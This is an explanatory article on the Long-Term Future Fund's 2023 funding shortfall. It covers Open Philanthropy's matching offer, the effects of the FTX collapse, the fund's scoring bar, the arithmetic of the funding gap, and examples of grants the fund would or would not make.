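# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding appeal and Open Philanthropy's matching offer

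## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and who paid for it before 2023?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled donation fund that ran from 2017 to 2026 and made mostly small grants to people and projects working to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly those from artificial intelligence. In a pooled fund, donors combine their money, and a few fund managers, who know the field better than most donors do, choose which applicants to support. In August 2023, the LTFF announced that it lacked the money for grants it wanted to make. Its largest backer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stopped giving it fixed sums and instead offered, for a limited time, to give two dollars for every dollar that others gave. By then, the fund's grantmaking had grown about sevenfold since 2020, and it had come to rely on a few large funders to pay for that growth.

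The fund's purpose came from effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Longtermism, a view common in part of that movement, holds that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. On this view, the harm from a disaster that ended civilisation would go far beyond the immediate deaths. The fund acknowledged on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, that it is very difficult to know whether anything done now improves the distant future, and that organisations have to judge their work by proxies. Donors did not strictly need to accept longtermism to support the fund, though. When a sceptic of longtermism criticised it in 2023, a member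 of its team replied, in the discussion under a post by EA Funds, that relatively few of its grants depended on that view. Many probably did depend on a more ordinary belief, that AI or pandemics had a real chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe within the next 20 to 100 years.

### The organisations around the fund

EA Funds ran the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Global Health and Development Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that build up the effective altruism community. EA Funds began in 2017 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which developed much of it while at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and it split off in 2020. By EA Funds' own count, the four funds moved more than $35M in 2022.

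The LTFF and EA Funds operated under the legal status of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, and were not charities themselves. A gift to the LTFF was a gift to one of those two charities, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told donors in *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for the sixteen months to that date. Effective Ventures was formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*, so grant records from 2021 and early 2022 list the Centre as the recipient of money meant for the LTFF.

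Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was separate from this structure. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It had its own staff and programmes in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, so it worked in the same field as the LTFF while also giving the fund money. Asya Bergal worked for both, becoming chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and taking a job at Open Philanthropy two months later.

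### How the fund chose its grants

At the end of 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) had five managers, all volunteers. They held three application rounds a year, each with about 50 applications, and gave away about $450,000 per round. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the fund had replaced the rounds with rolling applications in mid-2021. Anyone could now apply at any time for almost any kind of project related to the long-term future. Few other funders offered that, and Bergal believed it brought in good proposals that nobody else would have seen.

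The fund also stopped requiring a public write-up of every grant. Bergal, who posts as abergal on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, explained in a comment there that the publicity had kept some people from applying. An applicant might worry about how future employers would react, or want money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to be the default funder for individuals and new organisations, and thought this was worth some loss of transparency.

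Small grants suited the way the fund's managers worked. Oliver Habryka, one of the five managers, said in the fund's 2020 question-and-answer session that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would use almost the whole budget. He also doubted that the managers had the capacity to hold a $1M organisation to account. They could, however, quickly assess a person with a plan and take a risk. The fund accepted that many projects would fail so long as a few did very well, and it used grants to support people through a career change or a first piece of independent research. In late 2021 it gave $2,230 for six weeks of self-study in data science and forecasting, and $305,000 for a summer fellowship that brought researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.

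Bergal described the LTFF as closer to a collection of managers than to a single body, and strong enthusiasm from one manager could get a grant approved that others would have turned down. A $200,000 grant in February 2022 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money, shows how one manager reasoned. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated it, wrote in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues that he was backing three capable engineers and a cohesive team, and he had not needed to decide whether play-money prediction markets were a good idea.

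By 2023 most of the managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3M. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1M. The average grant was similar in both periods (roughly $38,000 in the first and $35,000 in the second), so the total grew almost entirely because the fund made more grants.

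The share of applications that received a grant also rose, from about 16% to 30%, which could mean that standards had slipped. In the spring of 2021, after the team had changed and several guest managers had joined, Bergal said she thought the old team would have made similar decisions on the same applications. She knew the fund's decisions well, but she was judging her own fund, and most of the expansion had not yet happened.

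### Where the money came from

Individual donors could support a fund that spent $1.3M a year. In March 2021, Bergal warned in a forum post, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021), that their donations were no longer enough. The current round had drawn 129 applications. The managers had rejected 33 after a first look and expected to fund 20 to 30 of the rest, at a cost of $1.5M to $2M. That was three to four times what the fund had spent in any of the previous five rounds, and most of the money it had. She now thought the fund could spend $4M to $8M in 2021 without lowering its standards, up from her earlier guess of $2M. Part of the increase came from larger requests. The median request had risen in two years from about $25,000 to about $50,000, as applicants proposed larger projects and asked for higher salaries.

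The EAIF, a sister fund, was in a similar position. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, commented under the same post that it had $1.8M and would want $3M to $6M for the year. He estimated that it would probably be about $1M short after the donations he expected by November.

A reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not simply give the LTFF $1M a year. Bergal answered that the fund would probably turn to institutions if the gap persisted, and that it had just applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs rounds in which several recommenders judge applicants on behalf of wealthy donors. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, each donor decides how far to trust each recommender, and software combines the estimates into suggested sums. The first round of 2021 led Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give the LTFF $675,000,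 according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the second round he gave the LTFF $1,417,000 and the EAIF $699,000, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Habryka was a recommender in both rounds.

Open Philanthropy followed with $2,583,000 for the LTFF at the end of 2021. *Long-Term Future Fund*, the payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues for the last months of that year, lists this grant beside Tallinn's $1,417,000, and the two total exactly $4M. Since Tallinn's figure came from the recommenders' estimates, it looks as if Open Philanthropy worked out what the fund needed and paid the remainder, though neither funder described it that way. If so, a larger gift from Tallinn would have meant a smaller one from Open Philanthropy, which matters to anyone considering a gift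 to a fund with one very large backer.

The grants in the fund's three payout reports for 2021 total about $4.7M, near the bottom of Bergal's range. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy together had given almost the same amount, but most of it arrived too late in the year to pay for those grants and went towards later ones. Bergal concluded in the December report that small donors would probably not be able to sustain the fund's grantmaking, and that the fund would rely mainly on larger funders from then on.

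In February 2022 Open Philanthropy made two grants to EA Funds, totaling $7,783,000 over two years, for the LTFF and the EAIF to give away. That total probably includes the $2,583,000, because subtracting it leaves a round $5.2M. Adding the two figures would therefore probably count the $2,583,000 twice. Open Philanthropy also made other grants to EA Funds, including $4,929,000 for the EAIF, which it described as following the February 2022 support. It supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

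### Two shocks in November 2022

For most of 2022, money for longtermist projects seemed plentiful, largely because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up a charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, which launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The LTFF funded the same kind of work. The foundation had given out $160M by September 2022, according to a Forbes figure cited in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis that guessed that 50% to 80% had gone to longtermist causes. Even the low end of that guess, $80M, is eight times the roughly $10M that the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported giving in all of 2022.

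FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before in an open letter, warning of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). People who had planned their year around a promised grant had to look for other funding. Some who had already been paid tried to return the money before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023).

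Open Philanthropy, which had no money in FTX, was the obvious place to turn. Within days, it paused most of its own new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained why in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. With FTX gone, many more projects would be asking Open Philanthropy for support, so it would have to raise its bar, the standard a project must meet to receive money. Its budget had also shrunk because share prices had fallen, particularly those of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meanwhile, the number of people doing longtermist work and Open Philanthropy's own rate of spending had both been rising.

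The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy would still honour existing commitments, protect its core grantees from serious disruption, and consider urgent requests, especially small ones, that were very likely to meet a higher standard. It also invited Future Fund grantees left without funding to apply on the same terms as everyone else.

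Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about whether a higher bar was the right response. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend much more for a year or so. Another answered that support from FTX did not prove a project was worth saving, and suggested three months of exit funding for people whose projects had collapsed. A third pointed out that the crash had wiped out only the money, not the talent, the ideas or the vetting already done, so each remaining dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. That is a strong argument for spending more, but not an argument against raising the bar. As the same reader accepted, when money is scarcer and the projects are as good as before, the weakest project still worth funding is better than it used to be.

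The new bar came in January 2023. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the pause had ended about a month earlier and described how Open Philanthropy had decided what it could still afford. Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX-linked funders, by asking of any pair which grant they would make if they could make only one. They then worked out how much they could spend each year if the capital was to last between 20 and 50 years. At a real return of 5%, it would last 20 years if they spent about 8% of the initial capital each year, and 50 years if they spent about 5.5%. Finally, they divided the ranked list into tiers and looked at what it would cost to fund everything down to a given tier.

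They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant would be quick to investigate. Of the money Open Philanthropy itself had granted to longtermist projects over those 18 months, about 40% would have fallen in the top four tiers and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify. He called the exercise "very messy" and said they had relied heavily on intuition to choose the cut-off.

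Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. He calculated that it could roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up the capital in about 20 years. But close to half of the dollars Open Philanthropy had recently granted would not have met the new bar, and it told readers to expect more discontinued grants than usual.

Projects that lost one funder, or failed to win another, could still apply to the LTFF. Bergal and colleagues report that applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. Much of that rise came before FTX failed, so the funding shocks account for only part of it. The shocks did make each decision harder, because applicants the LTFF rejected had fewer other funders to try, and the aftermath of the collapse took up nearly all of one manager's time. At the end of 2022,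 the LTFF also raised its own bar for funding.

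## Why did the fund run short in 2023, and how was the gap calculated?

Raising the bar at the end of 2022 did not bring the LTFF's spending down. It granted a little over $700,000 a month between March 2022 and March 2023. Bergal and colleagues told donors that it spent about $1M a month in March, April and May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending, and donors were giving it between $100,000 and $120,000 a month.

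The LTFF had already spent more than it took in during 2022. It paid out $12M and received only $7.4M, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), the longer of two appeals from August 2023. (Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh.) The fund must have covered the other $4.6M from money raised earlier. Elsewhere it put its 2022 grants at about $10M, which would make the difference smaller, but on either figure it was using up its savings. The EAIF also paid out more than it received in 2022, with $13M in payments against $10M in donations.

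The fund also had a policy of keeping little in reserve. If donations were unusually high one month, the managers would spread the money over the next few months, but they did not save from one year to the next. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post from August 2023, gives three reasons: the managers did not consider themselves experts on when longtermist money is best spent, they could not invest idle donations as freely as a foundation could, and donors had complained in the past about funds that were slow to pay out. In a good year, the managers would look for more applicants and lower the bar for funding. If income fell, they would have to cut back within months, by raising the bar or sending applicants to other funders.

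### Why donations fell

Parikh announced the shortage on 2 August in a post for EA Funds. He wrote that donations to the LTFF and the EAIF had been declining for a year, and attributed some of the decline to cryptocurrencies and technology shares doing worse than the year before. Four weeks later, he and Zhang put more weight on the collapse of FTX, which had left other longtermist organisations short of money and looking for donors too. They gave no figures for how much each cause had contributed.

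The fund's own numbers do show a fall in donations from sources other than Open Philanthropy. The fund received $7.4M in 2022, of which Open Philanthropy gave either 40% or 45% (the fund has published both figures). Other donors therefore gave $4.1M to $4.4M, or about $340,000 to $370,000 a month. By the summer of 2023, they were giving about a third of that. This comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because the 2022 average includes December, when many people do their giving, and may include large gifts from institutions, while Parikh based his 2023 figure on a few ordinary months.

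EA Funds also publishes a chart of donations. A forum user named Ricardo analyzed it in *EA Funds: a simple analysis of grants* and found that donations were lower in 2023 than in the previous three years. The other funds seem to have been affected too, which would suggest a general cause, such as the markets or FTX, more than anything specific to the LTFF. But Ricardo ran the analysis in early December, so the 2023 data were incomplete. A member of the EA Funds team added that the chart covers only individual gifts made through Giving What We Can, the partner site that most donors use. It omits institutions and some of the largest individual donors.

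The accounts of the charity behind the fund are even less useful, because they cover every project the charity housed, and the LTFF was a small part of the total. The income of the British half of Effective Ventures fell by more than half, from £140.6M in the year to June 2022 to £62.0M in the year to June 2023, according to the figures published alongside Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements*.

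A simpler explanation is that the fund had hardly asked for money. Parikh admitted that he had spent relatively little time on donors, and estimated that EA Funds spent roughly 100 times as much time evaluating grants as fundraising. The LTFF had also told its supporters little about what it was doing. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that several people were disappointed by the lack of detailed payout reports since the one covering 2021. When the fund began publishing again in August, one donor commented that they had been wondering about giving elsewhere because they knew so little about how the fund worked. After the fund did ask, donors gave or firmly promised about $1.1M in six weeks, so at least some of them had money to give and had been waiting for a reason to give it.

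### Raising the bar and holding back grants

With less money coming in, the fund became more selective. One manager, the principal investigator, assesses each application and scores it from -5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds the bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. In principle, a score of zero means the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score means it would do harm. The managers therefore expected most of the projects that scored between the old bar and the new one to do a fair amount of good.

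Bergal raised the bar to 2.5 after looking at how much money remained in the whole field and what other projects needed it. The managers then raised it to 2.9 because they feared that the LTFF itself would run out of cash.

Bergal and colleagues estimated that, if scores were consistent over time, the first increase in the funding bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. In the summer of 2023, the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar. Together, these changes mean that out of 100 grants the LTFF would have made in early 2022, about 72 would have passed the new bar, and the fund would have paid about 43 of those without delay.

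The scores may not have been precise enough for such fine distinctions. The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that its managers focused on whether an application would reach the bar, and took less care over the exact score once it was clearly above or below. Managers had little reason to distinguish carefully between a 2.8 and a 3.1 when the bar was 2.5, but that difference determined who received money once the bar rose to 2.9.

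The managers held some applications until more money came in and tried to interest outside funders in others. Zhang said both took time. He put the fund's typical response time at about a month and the average at about two, so some applicants waited far longer. A volunteer organiser suggested offering promising applicants a third of what they had asked for, saying even 30% was better than a rejection. Parikh answered that many applicants already proposed several budgets and that the fund did adjust them. He was wary of adjusting them too far, since someone who depends on a grantmaker may feel unable to refuse a bad deal.

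Some of the hardest cases came from graduates of SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with experienced mentors. The LTFF had helped create this demand by giving the programme $316,000 in June 2022. A year later, many participants wanted money to continue the research they had started there. Habryka called their applications highly time-sensitive and better than usual. Graduates could not easily wait for donors' December gifts and might have to take other jobs. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support a much lower proportion.

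### The two calculations

In the 2 August post, Parikh started from the $1M a month that the LTFF wanted to spend. He expected donors to give $120,000 a month without any special effort, which Open Philanthropy's new offer of two dollars for every dollar donated would raise to $360,000. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84M over six months, in grants that the managers thought worth making but could not pay for. Since the match would also triple new donations, he estimated that another $213,000 a month from donors, about $1.27M over the six months, would close the gap.

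The last step does not work because Open Philanthropy had capped its contribution at $3.5M per fund. The $720,000 that Parikh already expected over six months and the extra $1.27M add up to $1.99M. Matching all of it would have cost Open Philanthropy $3.98M, about $480,000 over the cap. To reach $6M with $3.5M from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF needed $2.5M from other donors, about $1.78M more than Parikh already expected.

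In Parikh's calculation for the EAIF, Open Philanthropy's matching payment did fit under the cap. The fund wanted $800,000 a month and expected $67,000 in donations, or $200,000 after matching. That left a gap of $600,000 a month, or $3.6M over six months, which $1.2M in extra donations would have closed once matched. Open Philanthropy would have had to pay about $3.2M in total.

By 29 August, Linch and calebp had raised the LTFF's target to $6.2M by adding $200,000 for its donors' share of six months of EA Funds' operating costs. Open Philanthropy had been covering EA Funds' whole operating budget, but EA Funds was considering charging part of it to donors. Linch and calebp now expected about $700,000 in donations, or $2.1M with the match, leaving a gap of $4.1M. They asked donors for another $2M. Open Philanthropy would match the first $1.05M with $2.1M, and the remaining $950,000 would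 be unmatched.

| LTFF, over six months | 2 August | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount wanted | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Expected donations | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| Match on expected donations | $1.44M | $1.4M |
| Gap | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations needed, by EA Funds' reckoning | $1.27M | $2.0M |
| Total Open Philanthropy would have to pay | $3.98M | $3.5M |

The gap had grown by only about $260,000, but the request for extra donations had grown by more than $700,000. About $500,000 of that increase came from respecting the cap, $200,000 from operating costs, and the rest from a slightly lower forecast of donations. Zhang and Parikh did not mention the earlier mistake, but Open Philanthropy's payments come to exactly $3.5M in their new version.

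They made a similar calculation for the EAIF. They now sought $5M for it, including $200,000 for operations, and expected $1.2M after matching. To fill the remaining $3.8M, they asked for $1.3M in extra donations, with matching to cover the rest. The EAIF's target was less certain than the LTFF's. They had based it on the share of the fund's past spending that they believed would meet Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. Open Philanthropy had given only brief input, and they had not checked whether it agreed.

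Neither calculation subtracted the reserves. If the LTFF had been willing to spend all of the $992,870 it held in early July, the 29 August gap would have been closer to $3.1M. The LTFF had good reason to keep some of that money, since a fund needs cash to meet its commitments, but the posts did not discuss the choice.

The forecast of donations was probably too low as well. Parikh had extrapolated from recent months, although the next six months included December. In a comment under the second appeal, Zhang guessed that an ordinary fundraising post in November would have brought in $1M to $2M from year-end donors, or $3M to $5.5M after matching. By that estimate, the gap would have been $700,000 to $3.2M. The fund would still have been short for most of the autumn, when the MATS graduates needed answers.

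### How the gap depended on the bar

The $6M target depended on a judgement about which projects deserved money. To estimate the cost of different funding bars, Parikh ranked all applications from the previous six months by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Funding everything above 2.5 would take about $5M over six months, according to the Long-Term Future Fund. A bar of 2.0 would take about $7.5M. The bar at the time, 2.9, corresponded to a budget between $1M and $5M.

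The fund expected $2.1M after matching, which leaves a gap of $5.4M at the lowest of these bars and $2.9M at the middle one. The gap would be smaller at a bar of 2.9, and a high enough bar would remove it. The gap measures how far the fund would have to depart from the standard its managers thought right. It does not mean that the fund was about to be unable to pay its bills.

The ranking also shows that the shortfall came partly from an increase in strong applications. Before November 2022, when the bar was 2.0, the LTFF had never spent as much as $7.5M in six months, because too few applications met that bar. By 2023, funding the applications that met it would have cost more than the fund had ever spent in six months. Even if donations had held steady, the fund would have had to raise more money or set a higher bar.

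The two August estimates differ, and the difference is unexplained. The post on marginal grants put the cost of a 2.5 bar at $5M. The appeal at the end of the month put it at $1M a month, or $6M, using the bar Bergal had set after November 2022, which seems to be the same one. The lower figure would have cut the gap by about a quarter.

The case for closing the gap therefore depends on whether 2.5 was the right standard. Bergal had chosen it by comparing the LTFF's weakest grants with what the same money might do elsewhere in the field. That is the right comparison for a donor, but the fund published no calculation that an outsider could check. The managers were not unanimous either. Habryka thought the next $1.3M, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2M, roughly half the shortfall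 stated in the appeal.

One reader doubted that the fund was short of money because its public statistics page showed about $2M in the bank. He said a list of 20 unfunded grants worth $10M would be more persuasive, and predicted that some crypto magnate would then close the gap quickly. Zhang confirmed that the account held $1.8M but said that the fund had already promised part of it to grantees and not yet paid them. The fund was also giving out more each month than it received, even after raising its bar for grants twice. Zhang directed the reader to the new post on what the fund would support at each budget, and the reader accepted the explanation. A bank balance is a poor measure of available money for a fund that commits grants weeks before it pays them, and even $2M would have covered only two months at the rate the managers wanted.

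### Was the field short of money or of grantmakers?

The LTFF made its appeals during a wider debate about AI safety funding. In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with an LTFF grant, had written *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than good projects, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. He based this on conversations and did not know whether the change would last.

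Some figures supported the older view. A commenter recalled a 2021 article in which Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the money committed to effective altruism had grown by about 37% a year since 2015 and the number of committed members by only 14%. In August 2022, before FTX failed, Todd reported that the committed money had halved as share and crypto prices fell. The commenter estimated that AI safety funding had been flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year.

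Another commenter traced the shortage to the collapse of FTX, which had given out a lot of money under a low bar, encouraging people to start projects and others to join the field. These people stayed after the money disappeared, and some months later they applied in large numbers to the funders that were still open. If this is right, it explains why the shortage became common knowledge only in the summer. One researcher wrote in *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023) that he had spent about six months asking people in the field whether to do research or earn money to donate, and nobody had told him that funds were short. He said he had started a project because he overestimated his chance of getting a grant.

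The replies to that post contained the best evidence that the problem went beyond the LTFF. Lightspeed Grants, a separate funding round for similar work, had received about 600 requests for a total of $150M. One of its evaluators had found $15M to $20M in grants that met the standard he had previously used for the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought he would have found another $5M to $10M with more time. The round would give out only $5M to $10M. The evaluator was almost certainly Habryka, who was writing to applicants on Lightspeed's behalf, so this evidence was partly an LTFF manager's judgement of a different set of applications. Manifund reported that it had committed $670,000 of its $1.9M budget and could usefully distribute another $1M immediately.

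Others thought the real shortage was of people to assess grants. Open Philanthropy staff had told one commenter on Wentworth's post that they had too few qualified AI safety grantmakers to give money away faster. Another commenter noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3M, while the LTFF had made 135 averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff will favour large grants to organisations it knows, and individuals will get too little funding even when there is plenty of money. A third commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding, which funders do when money is the limit.

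Bergal, who worked for both funders, explained in the LTFF's question-and-answer session that September why Open Philanthropy did not simply pay for the grants that the LTFF could not. She estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. She thought the grants that Habryka was most excited about were probably in technical AI safety, where Open Philanthropy had no open application process and one full-time grantmaker. It might still fund some of the MATS graduates. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing every application that the LTFF liked but could not afford. Habryka thought it lacked the staff to take on the LTFF's grants, about 250 a year, which the LTFF handled with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time people.

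Both sides of the argument had a point. Open Philanthropy had far more money than the LTFF but could not review hundreds of small requests. The LTFF could, though slowly, and its managers had already assessed and approved the grants they were holding back, which lacked only money. By the time the fund closed in 2026, the more common worry was a lack of grantmakers to handle the billions of dollars expected from employees of AI companies, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

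## What would more donations have paid for, and what were the reasons not to give?

Donors could not tell from the $6M target what an extra $1,000 would do. The strongest applicants would be funded anyway, so a new gift would pay for the marginal grant, the weakest project that the fund could then afford. In an August 2023 post, the Long-Term Future Fund warned that donors tend to assume their gift pays for a charity's average work, or even its best. In the same post, Zhang and Parikh described the grants that the fund would add at each of five budgets.

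### What each budget would buy

Using his ranking of recent applications, Parikh grouped them by the smallest budget that would fund each one. A budget of $1.2M, for example, would pay for everything in the first two groups and $200,000 worth of projects from the third. Parikh and Zhang picked some applications at random from every group, and Zhang altered and combined them to create fictional but representative grants.

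| Budget over six months | Funding bar | Two of the invented grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution; $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to spend a year on interpretability (working out what goes on inside AI models); $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
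| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to spend nine months on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series about AI and the future into Spanish |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff of longtermist organisations; $85,000 for a PhD graduate whose earlier grant had produced little to try a more theoretical field |
| $10M | Below 2.0 | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI; $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not consider very useful |

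The $100,000 budget was mostly a thought experiment. With so little to give away, many of the managers would probably quit, and the rest would do more good by referring applicants to other funders. The fund already had about $1M in reserves and firm pledges, so $1M was the realistic starting point, and new donations would go to projects in the $5M group.

The quality of the grants falls slowly at first. In the top two groups, most applicants have strong qualifications or an institution that already wants them. The $5M group has more junior people with good mentors, and small pieces of supporting work, such as $2,500 for two weeks' research on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety. At $7.5M, the fund would give a second chance to someone whose first grant had disappointed. At $10M, it would fund work that its managers doubted, although Zhang and Parikh said that with so much money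 they might look for better projects themselves or save some of it. They ruled out projects they expected to do net harm, whatever the budget. A grant's price is a poor guide to its rank, since the most expensive example in the whole list is in the $1M group.

Zhang also described a kind of applicant the managers found hard to decide on, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted funding for 6 to 12 months of independent research. The applicant's mentor might be keen on the project while the managers were not. The applicant showed some signs of commitment, such as membership of a local effective altruism group, and of above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this type would score a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so it would probably have been funded in the summer of 2022 and rejected a year later.

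The argument for paying such people depends more on their potential than on the research they propose. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question-and-answer session, one manager said that most of the expected benefit came from the chance that a new researcher would turn out to be surprisingly good. The same manager put the cost of an extra alignment researcher at about $100,000 a year. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a later argument for supporting the fund, used the same figure, estimating that $1M pays for about ten years of one person's work. At that rate, the $4M difference between the second and third budgets would pay for about 40 years of work, much of it by people still finding out whether they were suited to the field.

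### How far to trust the list

Zhang and Parikh admitted several weaknesses besides the rough scoring. The descriptions left out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, although the person's ability and fit with the project strongly influenced their decisions. The calculation also assumed that a richer fund would not attract better applications. The final ranking probably did not match any one manager's view very well.

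Few people contributed to each score. One manager said in the September session that two or three people typically rated an application, with more for large or borderline grants. Another said that in the vast majority of cases one manager assessed the application and the chair checked the decision. The managers had been too busy to discuss grants much, so disagreements had little chance to surface. When they did argue, it was often about projects with large possible benefits and large possible harms, applicants who wanted unusually high pay, or whether to trust one enthusiastic colleague.

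The sample was also small. The list describes five projects, but the extra $4M in the $5M budget would pay for more than a hundred at the fund's average of about $35,000 a grant. The mix of subjects didn't match what the fund was doing by September either. One manager said in the question-and-answer session that the fund had recently decided to put nearly all its limited money into alignment, and that nobody on the team had objected. A donor who liked the August list's $15,000 conference on biological risks for 10 to 20 materials engineers might well have paid for alignment research instead.

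### The projects the fund narrowly rejected

In November 2023, Parikh and Zhang published a second list, of ten invented grants based on applications the fund had turned down for lack of money. They now had a better idea of how much they could spend each month, so they no longer had to cover five scenarios. They built each example from one to three real applications from the previous three months, changing details to protect applicants' privacy. They chose the most promising rejections, so the examples were stronger than the typical rejected application.

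The ten cost $467,000 in total, and nine of them concerned AI. One was $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three of a competition at a leading conference, and had already done fairly well with a smaller grant from the fund. Another was $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer to help a British AI ethics specialist with informal job offers from the US government get a green card. The one unrelated to AI was $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia would cope after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

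Several of the November examples look at least as good as the August examples at $5M. That makes sense if the bar was still close to 2.9, because a project just below 2.9 scores higher than most of those between 2.5 and 2.9. But the comparison is loose, because the November examples each have a paragraph about the applicant and the plan, while the August ones have only a line, and almost any project sounds better when it is described in more detail.

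A reader worried that the list would discourage people from applying and asked to see grants just above the bar as well. The reply was that those grants looked much the same, because quality used to drop sharply at the bar but no longer did. If so, the rejected projects were a fair guide to what the next donation would fund.

Some donors wanted to see real projects. In September, one asked for a public list of the applications that the fund would have supported with more money, along with their scores, so that others could fund them directly. A manager offered another invented example, a programme of events for AI safety researchers in New York. The donor replied that only real projects would be useful, since the fund's endorsement would help donors choose among the many proposals already on sites such as Manifund. Using invented grants protected applicants, but nobody outside the fund could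 check them, and the two people who wrote both lists were also raising the money.

### How much money could the fund use well?

The managers disagreed about how much more the fund needed. Habryka spoke highly of the next $1.3M, about $430,000 of which would have to come from donors, but had doubts about anything beyond roughly $2M in new money. The fund already had $1M, so he was confident up to a total budget of about $2.3M and unsure from about $3M, which is halfway through the $5M group. Lawrence Chan told Zhang and Parikh that the fund "could sure use an extra $2-3m". Zhang and Parikh wanted enough to cover the whole group.

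Habryka hesitated more over the fund than over the projects. He told the two appeal writers that he had "a bunch of reservations about the LTFF", was unsure of its future direction and had not been raising money for it publicly. In the question-and-answer session, he said he had recommended a modest sum because the fund had so few staff and took so long to reply. More money would do little for applications that the managers had not yet had time to read.

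### The drawbacks the fund listed itself

The August appeal gave three reasons not to donate that Linch and calebp did not expect to resolve. One was that the fund has little control over the people it supports. The director of a medium-sized organisation can supervise staff and stop a project that is going wrong, but a fund that pays hundreds of individuals mostly cannot. A grantee might publish dangerous information or damage the reputation of the wider movement.

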